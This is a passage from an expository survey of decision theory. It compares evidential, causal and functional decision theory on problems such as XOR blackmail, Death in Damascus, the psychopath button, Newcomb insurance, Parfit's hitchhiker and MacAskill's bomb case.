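W(pay) = −$1,001,000 × q − $1,000 × (1 − q)

W(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × q.

Paying is $1,000 worse at every value of q, so she refuses. FDT also recommends refusing.

Levinstein and Soares don't say how likely the termites were before the letter came, because the argument doesn't depend on it. But a figure makes it easier to see what paying achieves. Suppose 10% of houses have termites and the predictor considers 1,000 homeowners.

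| | 100 houses with termites | 900 houses without termites |
|---|---|---|
| **All would pay** | No letter; each loses $1,000,000 | Letter; each loses $1,000 |
| **All would refuse** | Letter; each loses $1,000,000 | No letter; no loss |

A hundred houses have termites in either case. Willingness to pay affects only who gets the letter, and it costs the group $900,000.

The predictor does not have to be perfect either. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, whether or not there are termites. A homeowner who has received the letter then has a credence in termites of about 0.001 conditional on paying and about 0.917 conditional on refusing. EDT therefore values paying at about −$2,100 and refusing at about −$917,000.

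The tickle defence relied on a desire that explained the correlation between smoking and the gene, but no desire or other part of the homeowner's character is linked to termites. Her act is evidence about termites only because the letter is true, and it would be true however well she knew her own mind. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge. They think she can avoid paying only if her credence that she will pay is zero, in which case EDT's formula leaves the value of paying undefined.

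This conclusion depends on the predictor foreseeing the act itself. Suppose instead that the predictor detects a disposition which the homeowner can also detect in herself. A homeowner who knew that she was disposed to refuse could infer from the letter that she had termites. Paying would then give her no evidence that she didn't have them, so an evidentialist would refuse.

An evidentialist who accepts the problem as stated can defend paying. Payers and refusers get the letter in different circumstances, so among people who have the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. The same comparison favours one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and the homeowner knows that she has a letter. The critic answers that the comparison is misleading because it leaves out people who got no letter. Refusers without termites lose nothing, and payers with termites lose as much as anyone else with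 termites.

The evidentialist can reply that she should use all her evidence, including the letter, but before any letter comes, EDT itself favours being a refuser. With a 10% chance of termites, a refuser expects to lose $100,000 and a payer $100,900, so an evidentialist who foresaw the scheme would spend up to $900 to bind herself not to pay. The same difficulty arises in Gibbard and Harper's variation on Newcomb's problem, where she opens the box before choosing.

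### Paying for more bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but prefer an example without an exotic predictor. John's captors have secretly tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, green for heads and red for tails, that matches the coin 90% of the time. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors erase his memory between the rounds, and he is certain he would make the same choice each time he saw red.

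John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence in torture is 0.9. If he does, he is the sort of person who pays, so this may be the second round, where he rigged the light to be red himself and it is no evidence of torture. In a version where one light is bright and the other dim, so that no two experiences are exactly alike, his credence in torture if he pays is about 0.867. John cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, so he should pay according to EDT.

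Yet half of the payers face torture, and so do half of the non-payers. Paying only adds red lights, which makes each one less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the question "why ain'cha rich?" therefore counts against EDT here. The tickle defence doesn't help, because what matters is what John actually chooses. Ahmed has argued that the charge of behaving like an ostrich should apply only to a theory that recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example with a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT doesn't recommend this, but John still wastes his dollar.

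### Association and effect in structural equations

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, argues that such disputes drag on partly because philosophers say that one theory does better than another without defining "better". He proposes to state the problems in structural equations, which statisticians use to represent causes. For the smoking lesion, let G stand for the gene, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for utility:

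G := f_G(ε_G)

A := f_A(G, ε_A)

Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)

U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U).

Each equation shows what determines the quantity on its left, and each ε stands for everything else that affects that quantity. An agent is one complete set of values for the ε terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets.

EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility of the agents who in fact do a. CDT maximises the average utility if everyone were made to do a, which Sjölander writes as E(U(a)). This measures the effect of the act, and we calculate it by deleting the equation for A, replacing A with the fixed value a in the other equations, and averaging over the whole population. With the figures used earlier, smokers are on average $783,000 worse off than non-smokers, but making everyone smoke would leave people $1,000 better off on average than making everyone abstain.

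Both are averages over a population, and Sjölander thinks an agent should care about her own case. Under his personal decision theory, she chooses the act with the highest expected utility for her, given her model of how each act would affect her. Suppose that smoking would raise utility from 0 to 1 for 60% of people and lower it from 1 to 0 for the rest. If everyone follows CDT as he defines it, everyone smokes and average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory and has a correct model, only those who benefit from smoking smoke, and average utility is 1.

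He compares theories from the standpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one of them, for instance through education. The best theory is the one that would produce the highest average utility. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory. Both results assume that agents' models are correct in the respects that their theory uses, and that the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts.

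The argument depends largely on its assumption about models. A correct model for personal decision theory tells the agent exactly what each act would bring her, while a correct model for CDT gives only population averages. Most causal decision theorists would let an agent use everything she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some already understand CDT in his "personal" sense. EDT is also at a disadvantage, because its followers rely on a correlation found in the actual, mixed population, although nobody would smoke in the population that the policy-maker creates. An evidentialist may also object to judging theories by the effects of an intervention, since that is a causal standard.

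CDT doesn't always do better on this measure. In Newcomb's problem, the theory someone follows may influence the prediction, and so her winnings, other than through her act. In that case, the theorem about personal decision theory doesn't apply. With the usual sums in the boxes, EDT does better by Sjölander's formula if switching the population from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by more than 0.001. He doesn't analyse XOR blackmail, but the table of homeowners shows that a policy-maker who turned 1,000 refusers into payers would cost them $900,000 and save no houses.

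## Objections to causal decision theory

CDT gives the answer most people want in the smoking lesion and in XOR blackmail. In those problems, as in Newcomb's, its advice is the same whatever credences the agent has about the states. Most objections to CDT rely on problems where its advice depends on those credences, which change as she makes up her mind.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978) retell the story of a man who met Death in Damascus. Death looked surprised, then said he would come for the man the next day. The man fled to Aleppo, where Death found him and explained that he had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. To turn this into a decision problem, suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book written weeks ago and based on highly reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if the book names the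 city he is in tomorrow.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives survival a utility of 10 and death 0, and starts the man with a credence of 0.6 that the book says Damascus. Then

W(stay in Damascus) = 0.4 × 10 = 4

W(go to Aleppo) = 0.6 × 10 = 6,

and CDT seems to tell him to go. But as he sets off he becomes more confident that he will be in Aleppo tomorrow, and therefore that the book says Aleppo. If the book is practically infallible, his credence that it says Aleppo equals p, his credence that he will go there, so

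W(go to Aleppo) = 10 × (1 − p)

W(stay in Damascus) = 10 × p.

Going is better when p is below 0.5 and worse when it is above. In either city, he will think he should have chosen the other. EDT avoids this problem. The man expects to die whichever city he chooses, so he is indifferent between them, or stays put if the journey costs anything.

### The psychopath button

A defender of CDT can attribute this to the situation Death creates rather than to the theory, since neither city is a good choice. Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) describes a case in which one option looks plainly bad. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she would rather live with them than die. She is confident that she isn't a psychopath, but also that only a psychopath would press the button.

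Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives pressing a utility of 10 if she is not a psychopath and −90 if she is, and doing nothing 0. If her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.05, then

W(press) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5,

so CDT seems to recommend pressing. Yet if she presses, she is almost certainly a psychopath and about to die. EDT values pressing at about −90 and leaves the button alone.

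Even some defenders of CDT grant that its advice to press the button looks bad. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) calls pressing "seemingly absurd". Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk-aversion may explain some of the resistance to pressing. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that Egan's case adds nothing to the older dispute, so anyone whom Newcomb's problem has not persuaded to reject CDT has no reason to reject it because of the button.

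Schwarz thinks the calculation above misapplies CDT. An agent who decides to press gains evidence that she is a psychopath, so she can't go on believing that she probably isn't one. Given her new beliefs, she should not press under CDT.

### Ratifiability and deliberation

Richard Jeffrey proposed, in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, that an agent should choose only an act she could stand by once she had decided on it. In the version causal theorists use, she imagines being sure that she will perform the act and recalculates W with the beliefs she would then have. The act is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher W. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem. Pressing the button is not ratifiable, but neither is leaving it alone, since an agent who is sure she won't press it will think she isn't a psychopath, so pressing would be worth about 10. Neither city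 is a ratifiable choice for the man in Damascus.

The man may have a way out if he can toss a coin that Death cannot predict. In *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, Harper (2022) points out that if the man is committed to letting a fair coin choose his city, the coin and both cities are each worth 5, so he has no reason to prefer any of the three. Harper quotes his former co-author Gibbard, who doubted the "strange requirement" that someone who finds two acts equally good must choose one particular mixture of them.

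Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) treats deciding as a process. The agent calculates W for each act, then averages these values, weighting each by her credence that she will perform the act. This average is the value of the status quo. She becomes more confident that she will perform the acts that beat it, revises her credences about the states to match, and repeats the calculation. Under one of the rules that Skyrms considers,

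P_new(A) = (k × P(A) + g(A)) / (k + G).

Here g(A) is the amount by which A beats the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't, G is the sum of g over all the acts, and a larger k makes the steps smaller. Suppose the man in Damascus starts with a credence of 0.4 that he will go to Aleppo. The status quo is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, and going beats it by 1.2. With k = 10, his credence that he will go rises to 5.2/11.2 ≈ 0.464, then to 0.484, and it settles at 0.5, where the two cities look equally good. For the psychopath button, suppose that everyone who presses is a psychopath and no one else is. If p is the agent's credence that she will press, pressing is worth 10 − 100p, which equals the value of doing nothing when p = 0.1.

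Causal theorists disagree about what the agent should do once she reaches that point. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, James Joyce thinks the traveller may go to either city, while Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT settles only what the traveller should believe, not where he should go. Levinstein and Soares find Arntzenius's view unattractive because CDT is meant to guide action. But Joyce's view, applied to Egan's case, seems to permit pressing the button. Schwarz says that the agent should be undecided, 90% inclined to leave the button alone and 10% inclined to press it, and that some process below the level of her reasoning will then determine what she does.

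Ahmed objects that an agent who is indifferent between two options can hardly be 90% confident of choosing one of them, unless she has given up her agency. Schwarz replies that someone faced with two equally good piles of hay can settle on one, and be confident of taking it, without thinking it better than the other.

Ahmed also imagines a second button, which kills psychopaths for a small fee but which non-psychopaths would press too. Pressing this button is better than doing nothing. Given a choice between the buttons, CDT prefers the first, since the psychopaths die either way and the first is free. So, Ahmed argues, CDT must also prefer pressing the first button to doing nothing. Schwarz answers that the value of pressing the first button depends on the alternative. When the alternative is the second button, the agent expects to press the first, so she thinks she is a psychopath and values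 pressing it at −90. When the alternative is doing nothing, she values pressing it at 0. Because the two preferences come from different beliefs, they can't be combined to show that CDT prefers the first button to doing nothing.

Equilibrium is less help when the traveller has to pay for the coin. In a case from Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), a seller offers him a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Levinstein and Soares value his life at $1,000 and price the coin at $1. Whatever his credence about the book, at least one city has a causal expected utility of $500 or more, while buying the coin has one of $500 − $1 = $499. CDT therefore tells him to refuse the coin, though he is sure to die if he refuses and has an even chance of living if he buys it. Harper reports that Ahmed called this "absurd advice".

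Levinstein and Soares also describe an unstable problem in which their objection to CDT doesn't depend on how the theory handles instability. The traveller can climb Mount Olympus, where meeting Death is worth $500 to him because he can talk to the gods, and missing Death is worth −$1. Each city is worth $1,000 if Death is elsewhere and nothing if Death is there. Both cities dominate the mountain, so every version of CDT that respects causal dominance rules out the mountain, and he dies in a city with nothing. This may not move a committed two-boxer, who is already used to the complaint that her theory leaves her poorer.

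### The adversarial offer

Two-boxers still gain money in Newcomb's problem. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causal decision theorist willingly loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them think her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer can't randomize his choice in a way that she can't predict.

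Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁.

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. For that box,

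W(buy) ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50,

and CDT tells him to buy. The seller sees it differently. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money, so she expects to make $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on the sale. Once he has paid, the buyer agrees with her. EDT uses the 25% from the start and buys nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an offer on Monday, after the seller has made her prediction on Sunday, to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. He knows he will buy one on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20, though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them.

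The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice better than chance, which matters because a causalist might deny that anyone could predict her well enough. If the seller is right with probability 0.5 + ε about which box the buyer takes, she can profit by putting in anything between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04. People are predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. Tossing an unpredictable coin would protect the buyer, but CDT never strictly prefers doing so, and a seller who sees the toss could empty both boxes.

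Ratifiability does not help either. If the buyer is sure he will take one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure he will take neither, both look worth buying. Another repair is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday the plan that CDT would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the Dutch book but not the loss in the one-day version. Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about letting the buyer hold several probability distributions at once and judge each act by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then refuse both of the seller's boxes and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he would no longer have a single credence for each state, which the formula for W requires.

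Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT tells the buyer to buy. On his version, an act must have the highest W given the agent's beliefs at the time of choice, and no act in the one-day offer meets this condition. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer should remain undecided and will make a profit on average. If she can foresee it, there is no stable state. Schwarz thinks that not buying is still intuitively better, but he could also accept that the norms of rationality don't settle this case. His version of CDT therefore doesn't recommend the loss, but if it gives no verdict, it doesn't recommend against the loss either.

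Schwarz finds a case from Dmitri Gallow harder. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A predictor has already guessed which box the agent will end up with and put $0 in it, $100 in the next one and −$100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent holds A. If she swaps, A probably contains −$100 and B $0. If she keeps A, it probably contains $0 and B $100. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A and swapping costs only $60, so under CDT she should swap, and she ends up $60 poorer. An evidentialist keeps her box and breaks even. Schwarz compares this with Newcomb's problem because the causalist starts with a worse box. The predictor puts −$100 in the first box of an agent who will swap and $0 in the first box of an agent who won't.

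### Betting on the laws of nature

A deterministic theory of physics can serve as a predictor, because together with a complete description of the past it implies everything that anyone will do. Adam Elga built a dilemma on this in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022), following earlier work by Ahmed. Fusco answers Elga's paper.

Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent is confident is true. Let H be the proposition that the distant past was in one of the states that, given D, lead to her raising her hand now. In the first problem, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. Since she believes D, it seems obvious that she should raise her hand. In the second, she gets a large sum m if H is true, whatever she does, and a small sum t for keeping her hand down. She can't affect the distant past, so this is a Newcomb problem,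 and according to CDT she should keep her hand down.

Elga proved that no single set of credences supports both answers. The letters below stand for the agent's credences supposing she performs each act.

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raises her hand** | a | b | 0 | c |
| **Keeps it down** | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because D and H together imply that she raises her hand, while D without H implies that she doesn't. Raising her hand is better in the first problem only if a > d + f. Keeping it down is better in the second only if m × (a + b) < m × d + t. CDT recommends keeping it down however small t is compared with m, so a + b must be at most d. Then a is also at most d, which contradicts the first condition.

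The algebra depends on what the agent holds fixed. When she supposes that she acts differently from how she will in fact act, she must suppose that either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. The first problem requires her to hold the laws fixed, and the second requires her to hold the past fixed.

Fusco replies that the agent need not use the same credences in both problems, even if she starts with the same ones. In her example, a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, is 75% confident that she will stay there tonight, but she could take a free bus to Secaucus. An accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he predicted that she would go. Staying has an initial expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so Skyrms's process makes her more and more confident that she will stay. In a second problem, the predictor has paid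 $20 into her bank account if he predicted that she would stay, and $5 waits in Secaucus in any case. She again starts out 75% confident that she will stay, but becomes sure that she will go, because going is always $5 better. Fusco thinks that the agent with the bets on D and H can likewise come to expect that she will raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second.

Fusco also disagrees with Skyrms. In the first New Jersey problem, Skyrms's rules keep the agent in Hoboken because of where her deliberation started, although going to Secaucus is also ratifiable and would get her $15. Fusco would let her choose any ratifiable act, even one that looks worse early in deliberation.

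Shifting credences may not be enough to escape Elga's proof, which applies to any credences with zeros in those two places, including the ones she ends up with. Suppose in the first problem she has become sure she will raise her hand, with a credence of 0.99 in D, and so at least 0.99 in H. If she holds the past fixed and supposes that she keeps her hand down, H stays true wherever it was true. D must then be false in those cases, so keeping her hand down would win the prize. Keeping it down is therefore at least as likely to win as raising it. To prefer raising it, she has to let the past vary in this problem but not in the other. The New Jersey problems don't have this difficulty, because no law of nature rules out any combination of act and prediction. Fusco says her approach doesn't need to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different, but Elga's proof seems to require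 an answer.

Joyce replies, in an argument Fusco discusses, that if D is true the agent has only one possible act and so no real decision to make. She should therefore consider only the cases in which D is false. On this reasoning, she should keep her hand down in the second problem. But in the first problem, it seems she should bet against a theory she is almost sure is true.

### Newcomb insurance

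Ahmed also argues in his book that CDT is inconsistent over time. Two-boxers rely on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports extending it to sequences of acts, and that CDT violates the extended principle. Schwarz describes Ahmed's example, Newcomb Insurance, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

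The clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet "right"** | $125 | −$75 |
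| **One box, bet "wrong"** | $75 | $75 |
| **Two boxes, bet "right"** | $25 | $25 |
| **Two boxes, bet "wrong"** | $175 | −$25 |

She trusts the predictor, so at the second stage she will bet "right". Knowing this at the first stage, she compares only the first and third rows. Under CDT she should take one box if she thinks the predictor more likely than not foresaw one-boxing, and otherwise two. But the second row beats the third in both columns, and the fourth beats the first in both columns, so either way she carries out a plan she knows is worse than another. Ahmed concludes that the original principle is "completely unmotivated", which would leave two-boxers without their main argument.

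Schwarz answers that the principle for single acts rests on the idea that you should make the most of your situation. At the first stage the agent controls only which boxes she takes, and should treat her later bet like someone else's act. Two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, she can't take both boxes and also make her later self bet "wrong".

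The comparison with two prisoners is imperfect, because they want different things, while the agent wants the same total payoff at both stages and learns nothing relevant in between. Schwarz accepts that this is puzzling. Suppose the predictor can foresee a firm decision but not how the agent will act if she stays undecided. If she could make both choices at once, his version of CDT would have her bet "wrong" and remain undecided about the boxes, with an expected payoff of $75. If she makes them one after the other, she should take one box and bet "right", with an expected payoff of about $125. He thinks the difference is legitimate, because she controls both acts together only in the first case.

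## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of a procedure

Causal decision theorists think two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma have chosen correctly, because neither could have brought about mutual cooperation alone. This defence is harder to accept when the players are exact copies of each other.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose someone copies such a program, runs the original and the copy on machines far apart, and gives both exactly the same inputs. Each must cooperate or defect, neither can signal to the other, and each cares only about its own winnings. With the sums that Yudkowsky and Soares use for a pair of psychological twins, the original's payoffs are:

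| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Original cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Original defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so CDT recommends it. If both programs follow CDT, each gets $1,000.

The argument for cooperating is that the programs must act alike unless a machine breaks down, so two of the four outcomes in the table can't happen. The original can't use a trick or a last-minute change of mind to defect while its twin cooperates, because the twin would do the same thing at the same point. The original can know in advance that it will get $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects. But if it is 99% sure that its twin will defect, CDT values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000, even though programs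 that cooperate in this situation always get $1,000,000.

A causal decision theorist can answer that her numbers measure what the act would cause, not what the program should expect to receive. She can add that because the program is deterministic, one of its two acts is impossible, so any theory that compares them has to suppose something that can't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but think this difficulty affects both theories equally and so gives no reason to prefer either one.

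Uncertainty about which of the two programs it is also doesn't help a CDT agent here, although similar uncertainty could help when Newcomb's predictor used a conscious simulation. Whichever program it is, it gets $1,000 more by defecting, and its goals give no weight to what happens to the other.

Most counterparts are less alike than this. Suppose the original has credence s that its twin's choice comes from the same reasoning as its own. Otherwise, it expects the twin to cooperate with probability c, whatever it does itself. Then

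EU(cooperate) = s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000

EU(defect) = $1,000 + (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000,

and cooperating is better whenever s is above 0.001. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, s has to be above 0.5.

A trivial difference, such as the colour of the walls, would probably leave s close to 1. A light that tells one program that the other has already chosen might lower s a good deal, because the program that sees it may start to reason that the other's choice is settled, while its twin saw no such light. Exact copies match even when they act on a whim, but similar players may match only when they think the problem through in the same way. A player who looks for a reason to exploit a cooperative twin may have stopped reasoning as the twin does. Extending cooperation to strangers who are alike only in being rational requires a further argument,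 known as superrationality.

EDT also recommends cooperating with a twin, because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates too. But the same reliance on evidence leads EDT to recommend paying in XOR blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends cooperating with the twin and refusing to pay the blackmailer.

### Dependence on a computation

Functional decision theory (FDT) takes account of more correlations than CDT does and fewer than EDT does. It counts only those that come from subjunctive dependence, the kind of relation that holds between two calculators working on the same sum.

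Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. If her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are correlated but not dependent in either sense. Had she bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a common cause. Humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently could build calculators that gave the same answers.

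### The functional rule

To apply FDT, an agent needs a model of the world that includes a variable for the output of her own decision procedure. Call it F(x), where x is what she has observed. She also needs a graph of what depends on F(x), whether causally or through a shared computation. She then does the following:

1. She supposes that the value of F(x) is one of her options, a.
2. She works out everything that depends on F(x), including her own act, the acts of any copies and any predictions about her. She leaves everything else as it was.
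3. She calculates the expected utility of the result.
4. She repeats this for her other options and performs the one with the highest value.

FDT maximises E(U | do(F(x) = a)), while CDT maximises E(U | do(A = a), x). FDT's intervention changes the output of a procedure wherever anything runs or models it, rather than changing one physical act as CDT's does.

FDT also uses observations differently from causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist updates her credences on an observation x and then compares her options. In FDT, x only determines which variable the agent intervenes on, so she can give weight to possibilities in which she never observes x. Updateless decision theory takes this idea further.

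The agent's model has to represent the output of a procedure that itself uses the model. This circularity is harmless because the agent can have a variable for F(x) without knowing its value, and Kleene's recursion theorem shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. It is harder to say what it means to suppose that F(x) has a different value, since a fixed function has only one output for a given input.

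### The earlier problems

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on F because the predictor has worked out what the chooser's procedure will output. FDT therefore gives each option the same value as EDT does and recommends taking only the opaque box. It still recommends this once the chooser has settled on one box and is almost sure that it holds the million. To evaluate taking the thousand as well, she has to suppose that her procedure outputs two-boxing, and on that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

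In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the gene gives the agent a liking for smoking, and that she can't tell whether she has this liking. Two procedures might therefore be controlling her act, one for each set of preferences. Let p be her credence that she has the gene. Whether she has it doesn't depend on a prediction of her choice, so supposing that the smoking-lover's procedure outputs "smoke" leaves p unchanged. But it raises expected utility by p × $1,000, because that procedure is in control only if she has the gene. FDT therefore recommends smoking.

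In XOR blackmail, the arrival of the letter depends on F but the termites don't. If the homeowner's procedure output "pay", her risk of termites would be the same and her costs would be higher, so FDT recommends refusing. CDT gives the same advice for a different reason. A causal decision theorist with termites and a letter thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had both, which means an infallible predictor would have been wrong. A functional decision theorist in the same position thinks that she would still have had the termites but would not have received the letter.

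FDT also gives stable advice to the man in Damascus. Whichever city he supposes his procedure outputs, Death's book lists the same city. He should therefore stay in Damascus if the journey costs anything, and if he is offered a coin that Death can't predict, he should pay $1 for it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In each of those four problems, either EDT or CDT gives the same advice as FDT, but neither does in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift into the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy but can't enforce the deal once they arrive. For the agent, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

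Once she has reached the city, CDT recommends keeping the money, because she is already safe and paying would gain her nothing. EDT recommends the same, because she knows she is safe, so paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. An agent who follows either theory, and knows in the desert how she will reason in the city, can't honestly promise to pay. The driver will probably notice and leave her behind.

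Under FDT, the agent supposes in turn that her procedure outputs "pay" and "refuse" on arrival in the city. Both the driver's judgement and her own behaviour depend on this output. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers, then

EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

EU(refuse) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

She pays, and would pay any driver who judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. Her calculation gives great weight to dying in the desert, even though by the time she acts she knows she survived.

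Yudkowsky and Soares defend paying mainly on the ground that people who would pay get out of the desert. They also argue that followers of CDT and EDT in the desert would gladly commit to paying, and that an agent who reliably acts as she would have committed to act gets the same benefit without having to commit. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that an agent may have reason to commit in advance and yet no reason to act later as if she had. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if, by its own standards, people should stop using it.

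Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay, but perhaps not because they accept FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case with Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor puts in the million if she expects the chooser to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. The two problems have the same structure, yet the most common view is that someone who sees the million should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the hitchhiker's debt to the person who saved her life may explain the difference. If so, a causal decision theorist can agree that the hitchhiker should pay, provided she values keeping her word at more than $1,000.

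### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case with the same structure in which FDT's advice looks disastrous. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

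CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the bomb, because if your procedure output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and not placed the bomb. He proposes a principle that he thinks any decision theory should respect, and that FDT violates: someone who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

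Abram Demski replied under the post that FDT judges a choice by the odds given in the problem, as they stand before the agent sees anything. By those odds, going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. He compares someone who objects on seeing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet with a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, loses, and then calls the bet foolish. The comparison is imperfect because you can still take the right-hand box, whereas the gambler can no longer withdraw her bet.

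Another reader pointed out that the theory's advice depends on whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it didn't, your response to seeing a bomb played no part in the prediction, and the theory lets you take the right-hand box. MacAskill's objection therefore applies only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

### When two processes compute the same thing

FDT can only be applied if there is a fact about which processes compute the agent's decision function, and MacAskill doubts that there is. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes exactly what ours does. MacAskill thinks the calculator's physical workings don't determine which description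 is right, and so nothing determines whether a predictor's simulation is running your procedure.

An account of computation could supply the missing facts, but most accounts allow one physical process to run many computations at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the structure of the agent's procedure, FDT might require her to suppose that the economy would change along with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out. However, he thinks other subjects need such an account too, since anyone who believes that a mind depends on the computation a brain performs must be able to say which computations are going on. That may be a good reason to look for an account, but it doesn't help an agent who has to choose without one.

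MacAskill also points out that a predictor may not model anyone's reasoning. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the most natural reading, FDT then recommends taking both boxes, because the prediction is only correlated with your choice. Yet the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some such cases. He also suggests that the dependence between your choice and the prediction might be partial. If a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children helps to explain how you choose, supposing that you choose differently may mean supposing that those Scots do too.

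This matters for Neal's predictor, which forecasts a person's choice from the choices of other people in the same category. FDT's advice depends on how many of those people reason much as the chooser does.

### A sudden change of advice

Suppose a physical process makes people inclined to take one box and also, by itself, causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats the process like the gene and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose someone looks at the process, sees that it will make you a one-boxer, and puts the money in for that reason. FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill imagines a series of cases between these two, in each of which the onlooker understands a little more about what she is doing. At some point a tiny change in her understanding must reverse FDT's recommendation, which he finds implausible.

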